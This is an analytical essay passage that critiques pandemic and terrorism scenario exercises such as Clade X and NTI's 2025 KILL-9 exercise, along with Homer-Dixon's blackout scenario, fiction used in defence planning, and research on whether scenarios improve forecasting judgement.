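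Global Health NOW's *Clade X* (2018) describes an exercise in which players first faced what looked like a natural outbreak, then learned that it was an attack by members of A Brighter Dawn, a splinter of an international organisation concerned with overpopulation. One member was a missing American researcher who had studied the relevant family of viruses. In the scenario, 150 million people died within a year of the outbreak, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018), or within 20 months, according to ScienceAlert. Eric Toner, who designed the exercise, said the toll could reach 900 million if vaccines kept failing.

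A Brighter Dawn was largely modelled on Aum Shinrikyo, according to ScienceAlert. The choice is awkward because Aum's biological programme failed at the step that the fictional group completes before the exercise begins. Toner said researchers were convinced that a group could make such a virus. He sensibly withheld the method to avoid providing a recipe, so outsiders can't check the most doubtful part of the story.

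The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, has run several exercises with the Munich Security Conference. The March 2021 scenario involved terrorists and a pathogen engineered in a poorly supervised laboratory, according to NTI. *Preventing the Next Biological Catastrophe*, NTI's summary of the February 2022 exercise, describes an attack by a state, which targeted a rival's cattle and started a human pandemic. In another Munich scenario, described in UN Dispatch's *Biological Weapons*, an engineered influenza virus escaped by accident from a secret weapons laboratory and killed 50 million people.

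*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the February 2025 exercise, which added AI. In it, a group called KILL-9 used AI tools for biological design to help engineer a virus. The group had plenty of money, trained microbiologists and virologists, and a self-sufficient rural compound where members hoped to survive. It obtained equipment and materials, including synthetic DNA, by posing as a biotechnology startup.

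| Exercise | Attacker | How it got the capability | Deaths in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clade X, 2018 | Fringe group | Its own scientists | 150 million |
| NTI, 2021 | Terrorists | Poorly supervised laboratory | 270 million |
| NTI, 2022 | State | State sponsorship | 120 million |
| NTI, 2025 | Extremist group | Money, scientists, AI and a false company | 60 million |

None of these descriptions features a network of strangers. KILL-9 comes closest to addressing what AI adds, but its designers gave the group nearly everything that earlier evidence suggests a small group would struggle to assemble. The scenario illustrates how AI might help an organised group that already has scientists, but it doesn't show that AI could replace them.

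Clade X's designers could leave out such difficulties because they were mainly testing what governments would do about an outbreak. The players debated travel bans, military aid and how to share a scarce vaccine. The six resulting recommendations all concern government policy, mostly on medicine and public health. The 2025 exercise paid more attention to prevention, and its participants discussed how to safeguard AI tools for biological design against misuse. But it too began with an outbreak, and its designers had already decided what money and skills KILL-9 had.

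The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security states on its page about Clade X that the inputs to its model were fictional.

The death tolls are estimates of severity in an invented case, and the exercise doesn't estimate how often such attacks would be attempted or succeed. If an attack like KILL-9's had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, 60 million deaths would mean 6,000 expected deaths a year. At one in a million, the figure would be 60, and the exercise provides no evidence about which probability is closer.

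Participants in the 2025 exercise, who had experience in AI, biotechnology and security, judged its scenario plausible and deeply concerning. Their expertise makes this judgement useful, but there were only 14 of them, and they made it after spending time immersed in the scenario.

### Homer-Dixon's blackout and the real one

Homer-Dixon's 2002 essay imagines an attack on the power grid that, unusually, readers could soon compare with a real event. The attack takes place at 4 a.m. during a heatwave in July 2003. About half a dozen small groups in California act at the same moment as others on the East Coast, in the South and in the Southwest. Power fails across the country, water and communications break down, and the economy stops.

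On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power without any attack on the grid. Power lines in Ohio had touched overgrown trees, and a software fault had silenced the alarms that should have warned the operators. The failure then spread to eight states within minutes.

The real blackout in 2003 supports Homer-Dixon's claim that small failures can spread quickly. He already had an example from August 1996, when the failure of one line in Oregon led to blackouts for four million people in nine states. The 2003 blackout gives less support to the rest of his scenario. The United States has three largely separate grids, so attackers would need to succeed on each of them to black out the whole country. Most people had power again within two days in 2003, and the economy recovered quickly. A later study estimated about 90 additional deaths in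 New York City, far below a catastrophe at any of the three scales.

Sabotage could take longer to repair than a blackout in which most equipment survives, so the comparison doesn't put an upper limit on the damage. It also provides no evidence on whether scattered teams could keep such a plan secret and act together, because the blackout involved no such teams. Homer-Dixon assumes they could in his first few paragraphs and spends most of the essay on the target's weaknesses.

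### Novelists in defence planning

Some governments have asked writers for ideas. From 2020 to 2023, the French defence ministry employed about ten science fiction authors, illustrators and other specialists as its "Red Team" to imagine threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. Military and scientific experts advised them. One early scenario featured a pirate nation formed partly by climate refugees. The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether they changed any decisions.

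Fiction that no government asked for can also get officials' attention. Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a lone scientist who spreads an engineered virus in New York. Judith Miller and William Broad of the *New York Times* reported in 1998 that the book had alarmed President Clinton and that he had asked officials how realistic it was. They retold the story with Stephen Engelberg in *Germs* (2001).

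It is therefore fairly well documented that Clinton read the book and took it seriously, but its effect on policy is much less clear. He had already made countering terrorism with weapons of mass destruction a priority in a directive of June 1995, three months after the Tokyo attack and two years before the novel appeared. He also consulted scientists in April 1998, shortly before he announced plans to stockpile vaccines and medicines. The novel may have made the existing policy more urgent, but it could not have started it.

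### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Even professionals tend to find a detailed story more believable than a simple one. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47% and the first group's was 0.14%, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the **conjunction fallacy**.

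Readers can make the same mistake with KILL-9. Its group has money, scientists, a compound and a false company, and each of these details makes the group easier to picture but that exact story less likely.

In tests described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who imagined several possible futures in detail tended to raise their probability estimates for all of them, so that the total exceeded 100%. Their forecasts did not become more accurate. A scenario may also match a real event by luck. NTI's 2021 exercise featured a monkeypox outbreak that began at roughly the same time as the real one of 2022. But the fictional outbreak was an attack that killed 270 million people, while the real one was natural and killed roughly 200 in its first two years.

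Scenarios are more useful for identifying the steps a group would need to take. To explain how KILL-9 obtained synthetic DNA, the designers had to invent a company that fooled the suppliers. Better customer checks might stop a similar group at that step. An exercise that began with the DNA order, with players acting as suppliers and police, would test prevention better than one that begins with an outbreak.

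A 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that the exercises improved participants' knowledge and confidence, though few studies measured performance in a later emergency. Governments may also fail to fix the weaknesses an exercise reveals. In July 2004 American officials rehearsed their response to a hypothetical hurricane that flooded New Orleans and stranded many of its residents. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later. Britain rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in 2016, but by June 2020 the government had fully addressed only eight of the 22 recommendations, according to the National Audit Office.

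Even a well-executed plan for a hurricane or influenza would be little evidence that authorities could find a secret group before it attacks, because neither hazard involves people trying to avoid detection.
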